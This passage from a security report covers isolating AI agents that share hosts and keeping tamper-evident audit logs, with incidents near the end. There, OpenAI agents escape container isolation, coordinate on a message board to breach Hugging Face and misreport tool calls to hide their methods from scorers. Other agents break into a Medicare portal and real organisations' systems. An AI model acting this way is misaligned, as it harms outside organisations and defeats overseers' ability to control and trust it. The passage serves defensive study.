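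Providers now explicitly promise to keep caches separate, though at different levels. OpenAI says it doesn't share caches between organisations or across regional processing boundaries, and keeps the stored numbers for at most 24 hours. It offers companies that serve several customers from one account a separate cache key for each customer, but says only that this "helps prevent" probing. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an older page, says that different organisations never share caches. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic now also separates workspaces within an organisation, but only for customers who use its service directly. They say that on Google Cloud caches are separated only by organisation, whereas Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* promises a separate cache for each project.

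A gateway can't always keep its customers separate by creating more credentials. Anthropic allows an organisation 100 workspaces, so a gateway with 101 customers must put at least two in the same one. The invoice firm can avoid the problem by opening its own account with the model provider. If it keeps using a gateway, it should ask whether the gateway passes each customer's identity through to the provider's cache.

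### Containers, virtual machines and separate hosts

Agents often write and run programs, for example to extract a table from a spreadsheet, which makes the machine they run on another shared layer. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but all containers on a host use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel flaw can be enough for code to escape its container.

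Two common alternatives to ordinary containers reduce what tenants share. gVisor puts a second, simplified kernel between the container and the host's kernel, which slows down programs that make many requests to the operating system. A micro-virtual machine, such as those Kata Containers creates, has its own complete kernel, and a small program called a hypervisor isolates it from its neighbours.

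| Arrangement | What tenants still share | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The kernel and the hardware | A kernel flaw or a careless setting |
| Container with gVisor | The hardware and a smaller part of the kernel | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the kernel |
| Micro-virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | A hypervisor flaw or a side channel in the hardware |
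| Separate host | The provider's network, storage and management systems | A flaw or stolen credential in one of those |

None of these arrangements limits what a program does with access it already has. If the owner puts her mail password inside the micro-virtual machine, a hijacked agent can use it there. Podala Narasimha's framework therefore keeps credentials out of the sandbox (the enclosed environment where generated code runs), blocks outside connections by default and uses a new sandbox for every session. A sandbox that served several users could pass one user's files or a planted program to the next.

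### The agent as the untrusted tenant

Hosting companies have long assumed that a customer may be hostile, and have built their systems to protect the other customers. Podala Narasimha's threat model applies this assumption to the agent itself: "we grant the attacker the agent." He trusts the kernel, the login system and the programs that enforce rules, but not the model, the harness process or any code the agent writes.

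The operator therefore has to enforce her rules outside the harness, as the mail server and the bank do with narrow credentials. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an agent manages software on a cluster of machines. The cluster's control program refuses any request from an agent to delete a running service, so the rule still holds if the agent steals a credential and contacts the cluster directly. The design is a proposal, and he reports no measurements of how many attacks it would stop or how much it would slow an agent down.

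The invoice agent's owner could run the spreadsheet program in a sandbox with no mail credential or network connection. The program would receive one attachment and return one table. An attacker who hid something harmful in the attachment could falsify the table but couldn't reach the other firms on the server or the owner's mailbox. The agent could still misuse its ordinary tools outside the sandbox, so it would also need the limits on access described earlier.

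### A cross-tenant breach through a shared queue

Isolating the machine isn't enough, as the case of Replicate shows. Replicate runs AI models for its customers and lets them upload models packaged as containers, so it runs code that strangers wrote. In May 2024 the security company Wiz reported that its researchers had uploaded one of these containers and used it to run commands on Replicate's infrastructure.

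The researchers' code shared a network environment with another program that had an open, authenticated connection to a queue of customers' requests. They could have used this connection to read other customers' prompts and change the results, without having to break out of the container through the kernel. The queue accepted their messages because the connection was already authenticated, which made the other program a confused deputy.

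Replicate fixed the flaw, and Wiz reported no theft of customer data. Giving each customer a micro-virtual machine would have helped only if the trusted connection had been outside it. The queue also needed to check which customer each message belonged to. Shared services like this can even carry messages between agents that should have no contact.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is one of the five gateways Sun and colleagues tested. It is also a widely used Python library for calling models from different providers in a common way, so it often runs where provider keys are stored. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site most Python developers install packages from.

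The added code searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. In version 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the code could run even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions within hours. LiteLLM's developers linked the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner they used when building their software.

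The attack did not use prompt injection or involve the model. A library runs in the same process as the harness and with the same permissions, so it can read the agent's credentials, change its tool calls or switch off its checks. Every dependency is therefore part of the trusted computing base, including packages installed only because another package requires them. The compromise of Trivy shows that tools used only to build the software are part of it too.

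Running the harness in a container would have limited the theft to the secrets inside the container, but those may be an agent's most valuable secrets. Credentials would be safer in a separate program that makes the calls for the agent, provided that program doesn't load the same library.

Operators can also pin their dependencies, which means installing only an exact version whose contents match a stored fingerprint. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM and didn't update that day avoided the malicious code. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would also have worked, because PyPI acted quickly. But both practices delay security fixes, and waiting a few days wouldn't protect against a malicious version that nobody notices for a month.

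### When the provider itself is untrusted

All the arrangements so far depend on the company running the server being honest and competent. The company's administrators control the hypervisor and can normally read a virtual machine's memory, including the invoice agent's passwords and the emails it is working on.

Confidential computing aims to remove the provider from the trusted base for data in use. Intel and AMD build the necessary functions into server processors. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

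1. The processor encrypts the memory of the owner's virtual machine with a key that the provider's software can't read.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The owner's own computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one she expects. Only then does it send the agent its mail credential.

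An attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. If the owner had built her agent with LiteLLM 1.82.8, the check would have passed because the fingerprint would have matched. Encrypted memory doesn't prevent prompt injection. The provider can still switch the machine off or see how much data it exchanges and when. The emails leave the protected machine whenever the harness sends them to a model, so the model server needs the same protection. Nvidia offers a version of this protection for its graphics processors.

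### Physical attacks on protected memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much these guarantees depend on who has physical access to the hardware. Each used a device placed between the processor and its memory chips.

Researchers at KU Leuven and their colleagues built a device called Battering RAM for about $50. It redirected memory accesses on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory, and bypassed the protections of both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In an attack called WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University only observed the memory traffic and recovered the key that an Intel server used to sign its attestations.

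The third attack, TEE.fail, extended this kind of listening to newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It extracted secrets from machines with Intel's and AMD's current protections. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could also forge valid-looking attestations and undermine the checks on Nvidia's protected graphics processors.

The two listening attacks work because the processors, to keep memory fast, always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An observer who can't read the data can still recognise when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern.

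A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one machine. Whoever holds it can claim that software is running inside a protected processor when it is running on an ordinary computer, where the provider can read everything. The owner's check in the fourth step would succeed, and she would send the mail credential to that computer.

Intel and AMD had already excluded physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are designed to resist. The protection is still useful against a criminal who breaks into the provider's network or an administrator who has only remote access, since neither can attach a device to the memory. It is much weaker against the provider, which can open the server. Attestation doesn't show the agent's owner who has physical access to the machine. If she distrusts the provider, it is safer to use hardware that she or someone she trusts physically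 secures. Otherwise the provider may be able to read the agent's data, and it may also control the log of what the agent did.

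## Records for audit after the fact

Suppose the owner opens her drafts and finds a £9,400 payment for a £940 invoice. In the laptop version, she would have watched it happen. Each of the three later changes to the agent is a separate reason she needs a record.

Nobody watches an overnight run, so anyone who wants to know what happened needs a record. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute. If the owner asks why it drafted £9,400, the agent generates a new answer from whatever remains in its context, and the harness may have replaced the relevant part with a summary hours earlier.

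When outside text can steer the agent, the same draft can have several causes. If the agent misread a genuine invoice, the owner should check the night's other drafts. If the invoice was forged, she should phone the supplier, and if a poisoned note misled the agent, she should search its memory. To tell which happened, she needs to know what the agent read before it acted as well as what it did.

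On the shared server, people who distrust each other may also have to rely on the record. A supplier who insists that the firm agreed to £9,400 has no reason to accept a file that the agent's owner could have edited, or one from the server's administrator if a fault on his side might have caused the error. An ordinary log is enough for an operator who runs an agent overnight on her own machine and has no one to dispute it with.

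### Audit, monitoring and debugging logs

Monitoring is meant to catch a harmful action while a person or a program can still stop it. A debugging log helps a developer find a fault, so the developer may record only a sample of events, overwrite the file every week and edit it freely. An auditor tries to establish, perhaps months later, whether the agent followed the rules and who was responsible for what it did. The auditor didn't see the agent act and may not trust whoever kept the record.

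One log can serve all these purposes, but a log that is good enough for one may not be enough for another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A dashboard that shows one sent email is enough for someone monitoring whether the service works, but an auditor who has only that entry can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

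Audit records are needed even when harmful actions are blocked, because somebody may have to explain why the agent attempted one or show who approved an exception. OpenAI's enterprise guide lists a minimum to collect: who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the context and policy that applied, the tool and destination, any approval, and the result. Without the result, an investigator can't distinguish a blocked attempt from completed harm. No single program has all this information. An access gateway can record what the agent attempted and under whose authority, while the harness has more information about the purpose.

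### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. They divide auditability into five dimensions, one for each part of an audit verdict. The examples in the last column apply these dimensions to the invoice agent.

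| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | An entry shows that the agent created a draft but omits the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a blocked attempt and the retry |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | No field shows whether the owner confirmed a new account number |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the employee who asked |
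| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | The administrator can edit old entries |

Most dimensions have one measure for whether evidence exists and another for its quality. If the agent takes 40 relevant actions and all 40 appear in the log, the action coverage rate is 100%. But if an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each action and the log keeps two of them, record fidelity is 40%. A log that covers 90% of a run's phases might lack one step or a thousand, so a separate measure counts what is missing. A run counts as auditable when the main measures reach thresholds that the operator chooses, though the paper gives no guidance on choosing them.

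Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when an auditor checks a rule against the record: comply, violate and undecidable. Undecidable is useful when the log couldn't have shown a violation, because people easily mistake a log with no sign of one for proof of compliance.

They then show that one missing field can make a rule uncheckable. The auditor can decide whether the rule was followed only if the relevant log entries, taken together, preserve every field the rule needs. If one of those fields appears in none of the relevant entries, the auditor can't decide, however many entries the log contains.

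Suppose the invoice agent may draft a payment to a new account only after the owner has confirmed the number. If the harness never records her confirmations, even 10,000 otherwise perfect log entries can't show whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues' proof follows almost directly from the definition. The result matters in practice because whoever designs the log decides which rules anyone can check later, usually before knowing which questions will come up.

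The paper's definition is slightly too strict. If a rule requires every draft to be under £1,000 and have the owner's approval, a recorded amount of £9,400 proves a violation even if the log has no approval field. The rule would still be undecidable under the definition. A practical checker should report a violation whenever the recorded facts establish one. The framework also covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields, so it can't yet handle a rule such as "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer".

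### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their case with evidence from before, during and after an agent's run. The evidence from before a run comes from Agent Audit, a program that looks for security flaws in source code without running it. In six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it flagged 617 problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

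These are security findings, so they are only indirect evidence about auditability, though it is plausible that a project that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The count may also include many false alarms, since only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 as likely false positives, which left 31 confirmed and 34 for a person to review. Most of those 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plugins, so the proportion may differ for the other six projects.

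Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model's reply typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so this is good evidence that detailed records needn't slow an agent down noticeably. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is much weaker evidence that Aegis would stop real attackers, because nobody adapted the attacks to get past it. Its records identify the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of requests behind the call.

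The third part tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' names from the text, attribution at the level of whole agents fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. This agent-level measure seems to be stricter than simple accuracy, because the other methods scored well below the 17% to 25% that random guessing among four to six agents would achieve. If it were simple accuracy, the method's result would be about the same as chance.

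This kind of recovery works only if the operator set it up beforehand. It identifies who wrote a text but not which tools ran, and it can't check a rule or repair an altered record. The researchers tested accidental damage but not an attacker who tries to erase the signal. They built all three tools themselves and haven't yet fully audited a deployed system.

### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes to it. Most designs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. For a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

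*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

Real fingerprints are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy function that covers one number from each entry. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number and keeps the remainder after division by 9,973. The first entry uses 1 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At 01:10, opened invoice 4412 | 31 × 1 + 4,412 = 4,443 | 4443 |
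| 2. At 01:12, drafted a payment of £9,400 | 31 × 4,443 + 9,400 = 147,133 | 7511 |
| 3. At 01:13, addressed it to the account ending 2086 | 31 × 7,511 + 2,086 = 234,927 | 5548 |

To hide the mistake, someone changes £9,400 to £940 in entry 2. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 138,673, which leaves a remainder of 9024. The stored fingerprint is 7511, so the mismatch reveals the edit. If the forger also replaces 7511 with 9024, the third fingerprint no longer matches, because it should now be 2586.

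A forger with write access to the whole file can replace that one too. The chain 4443, 9024, 2586 is as consistent as the original, and no one can tell from the log alone which came first. The forgery can be detected only if someone else has kept the number 5548. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without it.

(The toy function has a weakness of its own. Because £940 and £10,913 differ by exactly 9,973, they produce the same fingerprint, and a forger could swap them freely.)

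Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels. The last column is an inference from how each protection works.

| Level | Protection | Who can still rewrite old entries unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can write to the file |
| 1 | Storage that only accepts additions | Whoever controls the storage |
| 2 | Hash chain | Whoever can replace the whole chain |
| 3 | Digital signatures | Whoever holds the signing key |

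### Separate writers and changing keys

The agent should therefore not keep its own log. A separate program, running under an account the agent can't use, can accept new entries but offer no way to change old ones. A hijacked agent could send it false entries but couldn't remove true ones. The machine's administrator could still replace the log file.

Signing each log entry makes forgery harder. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the private key can recompute the fingerprints but can't produce the signatures. If the key is on the same machine as the log, though, an attacker who takes over the machine can sign a whole new history.

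Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect the old entries even then. If the invoice agent's server kept the log and the owner's laptop checked it, their method would work roughly like this:

1. The server and the laptop agree on a secret starting key, *A*₀.
2. For each entry, the server extends the hash chain and adds a code that only someone with the current key can compute.
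3. It derives the next key with a one-way function, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and erases the old one.
4. Later the laptop, which still has *A*₀, computes all the keys again and checks the codes.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 200 finds only the key for the next entry. He can't run the function backwards to get earlier keys, so he can't produce a valid code for a changed entry 150. He can delete entries, but the laptop will detect this when it next contacts the server. After the break-in he can write whatever he likes in new entries, and Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can prevent this.

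The scheme would convince the owner but not her supplier, because the laptop holds *A*₀ and the owner could use it to compute every key and forge the whole log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version based on digital signatures, which let people check a log without being able to forge it.

Changing keys are useful mainly for machines that are often offline. If a machine always has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending each log entry there immediately. A rented server normally has such a connection, so the owner could have its entries copied to a log service that the administrator doesn't control. Cryptography can reveal that entries were deleted, but preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or the printer that Cliff Stoll once attached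 to a networked computer to preserve its log.

### Outside anchors

Outside anchoring means giving the log's latest fingerprint to somebody who doesn't control the log. If the server had sent the fingerprint 5548 to the owner's accountant at 2 a.m., a rebuilt chain ending in 2586 would not match it. The accountant needs to store only one number and learns almost nothing about the firm's invoices. An anchor protects only the entries before it, so with hourly anchoring the log's keeper can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

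*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system for a log keeper whom nobody trusts. After each new event, the keeper signs and publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the entire log so far. A dishonest keeper can still maintain two logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. Those people can detect this only by comparing commitments. In this design, people who add events immediately pass the commitments to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible.

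Somebody must also check the log. If its keeper knows that nobody will ever examine an entry, he can change it without risk. Crosby and Wallach conclude that a log without frequent audits isn't tamper-evident, whatever cryptography it uses.

Checking a hash chain is slow because an auditor must process every event between two commitments. Crosby and Wallach instead combine the events' fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. To prove that an event is in the log, the keeper supplies roughly one fingerprint for each level of this tree, and 27 levels are enough for 80 million events. In a log of that size, the proof takes 3 KB, compared with up to 800 MB for a chain. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that Trillian, an existing program for such logs, uses the same kind of tree.

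Firms that share a server may have no outsider they all trust. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine record the latest fingerprints of the other machines' logs in its own log. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) develops this idea for services that distrust one another. A firm could then alter its past entries undetected only if the others altered theirs too.

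### What an intact log can leave out

A signed and anchored chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the last anchor, but not that they were true when the program wrote them or that every action has an entry. If a hijacked harness emails the order list to a stranger and writes nothing, the next entry still links to the previous one and the chain passes every check. Attestation wouldn't reveal the omission either, since it covers which software started, not what it later recorded.

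The measures in *Auditable Agents* have the same limitation. The action coverage rate is the number of recorded actions divided by the number of relevant actions that took place, but the log can't show how many took place. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases of a run. If the log contains no approval step, either nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase.

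The owner can make omissions harder by routing actions through a program that logs them first. For example, a program that holds the mail credential can write an entry, then send the message only if the write succeeds. But a full disk then stops the agent, and an attacker who has copied the credential can still send mail directly from another machine.

Comparing the agent's log with records that other parties keep can reveal missing entries. If the mail server sent 41 messages from the agent's account last night and the log has 40, one is missing. This works well for email and bank payments but not for a file that the agent only read on its own disk. If several agents use one service account, the mail server's count won't show which agent sent the unlogged message.

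The start of the log needs protection too, because an intruder could delete the whole file and claim that it never existed. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the server registers each new log with the trusted machine before normal use, so a missing log is noticeable. Signing an old log protects it only against later changes. As Nian and colleagues note, somebody may have changed it before it was signed.

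### Detection delay in the Medicare portal case

Records can shorten an incident only if someone examines them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

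| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
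| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file.

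Nobody at the agency knew of the breach for 84 days. OpenAI took nearly two thirds of that time to document the incident and most of the rest to send the email. It evidently had usable records, since it found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the delay is better explained by when and how it searched its records than by a lack of them. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the prime minister as saying that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. In the Hugging Face case, too, OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only well after others had contained it, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

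Nian and colleagues propose measuring audit detection latency, the time from a violation to the earliest point at which an auditor could establish it from the record. If OpenAI's logs already contained the necessary fields on 19 June, this latency would be close to zero and would miss the delay of up to 54 days before anybody documented the breach. An operator should also measure how long it takes until somebody checks the record and until the affected party hears about the violation.

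OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Such a review can miss access that the log did not record. The finding has independent support, though, because Australia's defence minister said that the portal held aggregated figures and no individual claims or medical histories.

### Harm, secrets and stated reasons

A good record can't get money back or undo a disclosure, but it helps to limit further harm. The Medicare notice came late, but it let the agency confirm and repair a flaw that outsiders could have used too. Prevention should get more of the effort when an action can't be reversed, but a checkpoint like Aegis can do both, blocking a call and recording it in the same few milliseconds.

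A more serious difficulty is that a complete log holds everything the agent has read. The invoice agent's log includes bank details, private emails and possibly passwords, all in one file that an auditor must be able to open. The file would be an obvious target for attackers, and it could reveal the warehouse's salaries as easily as the old transcript did. Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR also require firms to limit the personal data they keep.

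*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that stores fingerprints of inputs, outputs and tool parameters instead of the text. This protects secrets, but it means many rules can't be checked from the log alone. If an entry holds only the fingerprint of a draft's parameters, nobody can tell whether the amount was above £1,000. The fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy of the draft is genuine, so somebody has to keep a copy. A fingerprint also doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. A British account number has eight digits, so anyone who knew the other parameters could try all 100 million possibilities on an ordinary computer.

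Encryption avoids some of this conflict. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, every entry has its own key and a type that determines who may read it. The firm could let an outside reviewer decrypt the payment entries but not the emails, and the reviewer could still check that the whole chain was unbroken. When the firm no longer needs an old entry, it can use Crosby and Wallach's tree to delete the entry and prove that it removed nothing else.

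The log may also contain the model's own account of why it acted. OpenAI's guide says that records from the harness can often help explain the reason for an action. But a stated reason is also model output, and it may not describe what led to the tool call. An attacker's email could even dictate it. An auditor should record it as a claim and give more weight to what the agent had read and what it did. Even that evidence doesn't establish the cause, because, as Nian and colleagues observe, an ordinary trace shows each step but not what the step relied on.

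If the log includes the full input and the exact model version, an auditor can test a suspected cause by running the step again. Suppose the model writes £9,400 in its draft in 18 of 20 runs with a certain email in its context, and in none of 20 runs without it. That result would be much better evidence than the model's explanation. The log must contain the complete text, not just fingerprints of it, and the test becomes impossible once the provider retires the model.

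### Legal duties and a draft standard

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow "the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The text Sharif quotes doesn't mention hash chains or outside anchors, so a system could record events automatically and still let its operator edit the records. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk under the Act, but one that only drafts payments for a small firm probably isn't.

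These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Sharif's proposal, which dates from March, gives the earlier deadline.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif submitted it as an individual, no IETF group had adopted it, and it was due to expire on 29 September 2026. It is not an IETF standard, and the IETF says people should cite such drafts only as work in progress.

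The draft would still fix some common gaps. Each entry has 11 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the fingerprint of the previous entry. Denied actions and timeouts have their own outcome values, so the record can include blocked attempts. Signatures are optional and use the agent's own private key, which an attacker who took over the harness might also control. None of the mandatory fields identifies the person who gave the agent its task, so a firm whose employees share an agent would also need to record who assigned each task.

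## Deployments that meet several conditions at once

The invoice agent on the rented server reads email from strangers, runs unattended overnight and shares its host with other firms' agents. An owner who assesses these conditions one at a time can miss threats that arise only when two of them are combined.

The three conditions can combine in eight ways. The table is this report's own synthesis of the evidence on each condition, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A deployment used by one team does not count as "shared" if every member is allowed to see everything in it. Each row lists only the protections its combination adds, so a deployment that meets all three conditions needs every protection in the table.

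| Conditions met | Example | Threat this adds | Least protection to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The invoice agent on the laptop, with files the owner typed | Honest mistakes made with the owner's authority | Backups, and a bank that asks her to confirm payments |
| Untrusted input | A coding agent that reads public bug reports while its developer watches | An outsider steers an action she doesn't catch in time | No session that combines outside text, private data and a way to send data out |
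| Unwatched run | An agent that sorts a firm's own archive overnight | One mistake repeats until morning | A working copy the owner can discard, and caps on spending and running time |
| Shared | An assistant that two departments use during office hours | One user's data appears in another's answer | Each user's own credentials, and filters on stored text |
| Untrusted input, unwatched run | The invoice agent reading email overnight on the laptop | Persistence | A hold on lasting changes that outside text influenced |
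| Untrusted input, shared | A support assistant for several firms, with staff approving each reply | Spread between tenants | A separate memory and document store for each tenant |
| Unwatched run, shared | An agent that compiles nightly reports from several departments' ledgers | Unnoticed accumulation of access | A separate program that withdraws access after each job |
| All three | The invoice agent on the rented server | One message can persist, spread and gather access before anyone looks | A separate gateway for each tenant, a network that blocks outside connections by default, a log kept elsewhere, and someone on call who may stop the agent |

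The same product can meet different conditions in different deployments. Chen and colleagues list Cursor, a desktop coding agent with over a million daily users. When a developer watches it edit files she wrote herself, the deployment meets none of the conditions. If the agent then opens a bug report from the public, it is reading untrusted input, even though she hasn't changed any settings.

### How the conditions interact

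When an agent reads untrusted input and runs unattended, an attack such as memory poisoning has time to spread beyond the message that started it. If the owner is watching and sees the agent save a thief's account number to memory, she can delete it before anything uses it. If the agent runs overnight, it may put the number into twenty drafts, copy it into a summary and schedule a reminder to pay, and she will have to clean up all of these in the morning.

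Untrusted input and sharing let an attack on one tenant reach the others. Suppose each of ten tenants faces an independent 1% chance in a given month that an attacker plants a false entry in its agent's memory. With separate stores, the expected number of affected tenants is 10 × 1% = 0.1. If all ten agents read one common store, a single success affects everybody, and the expected number is

10 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.96

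The expected harm is almost ten times as large, and each tenant now depends on how carefully the other nine handle their email.

Malware already spreads this way through shared software. SC Media, summarising OWASP's roundup of AI incidents for the third quarter of 2026, describes a self-propagating attack that compromised more than 170 software packages with over 518 million downloads. That attack and a later wave also exploited the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, which gave the malware more chances to run. These attacks are evidence about the shared channel, but they were not prompt injections, so they don't show how easily text can manipulate a model.

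An agent that runs unattended on shared systems can become dangerous without any attacker. Each job may add access to a folder, a connector or an "always allow" approval, and nobody sees the total. If the agent gains one permission a night and loses none, it has 90 after 90 nights. Much of the danger comes from combinations of permissions, such as permission to read the payroll spreadsheet and permission to email customers. Ninety permissions form 4,005 pairs. If each permission expired after seven nights, the agent would never hold more than seven, which form 21 pairs.

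When a deployment meets all three conditions, these effects reinforce one another. A supplier's email could plant an entry in shared storage at midnight, another tenant's agent could read it at 1 a.m., and by 3 a.m. that agent might have acted on it using forgotten permissions.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in this evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The research model was far more active.

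OpenAI assumed that each agent's container would isolate it from the host machine, the internet and the other agents. But some work required extra software, so OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal package service, and many of them used the same credential for it until early July. The service didn't keep its users' activity separate, and agents noticed one another through it. They later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report says that its controls "balanced security and utility" as it then understood the threat.

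OpenAI invited the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. However, of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

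The agents ran code on 41 of the worker programs that serve datasets in Hugging Face's production system, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

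Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its logs and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI, which was investigating an alert on its own systems, found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the address of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. These matches connected the two cases.

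Wijk and colleagues then spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Because the transcripts were so long, they used AI agents for much of the reading, and they report that these agents were often unreliable. They looked at almost nothing from before 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out this narrow window. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside their remit.

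OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objects to the terms and wants outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as air crash investigators.

Agents had altered some of the evidence. Many aimed to hide their methods from the automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts misreport some tool calls, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, this happened only in small tests. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published, so neither document resolves the difference. The transcripts still showed the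 agents preparing to tamper, so a reader could tell where an entry stopped being reliable, but not always what the agent had actually run.

### Anthropic's and the UK institute's cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

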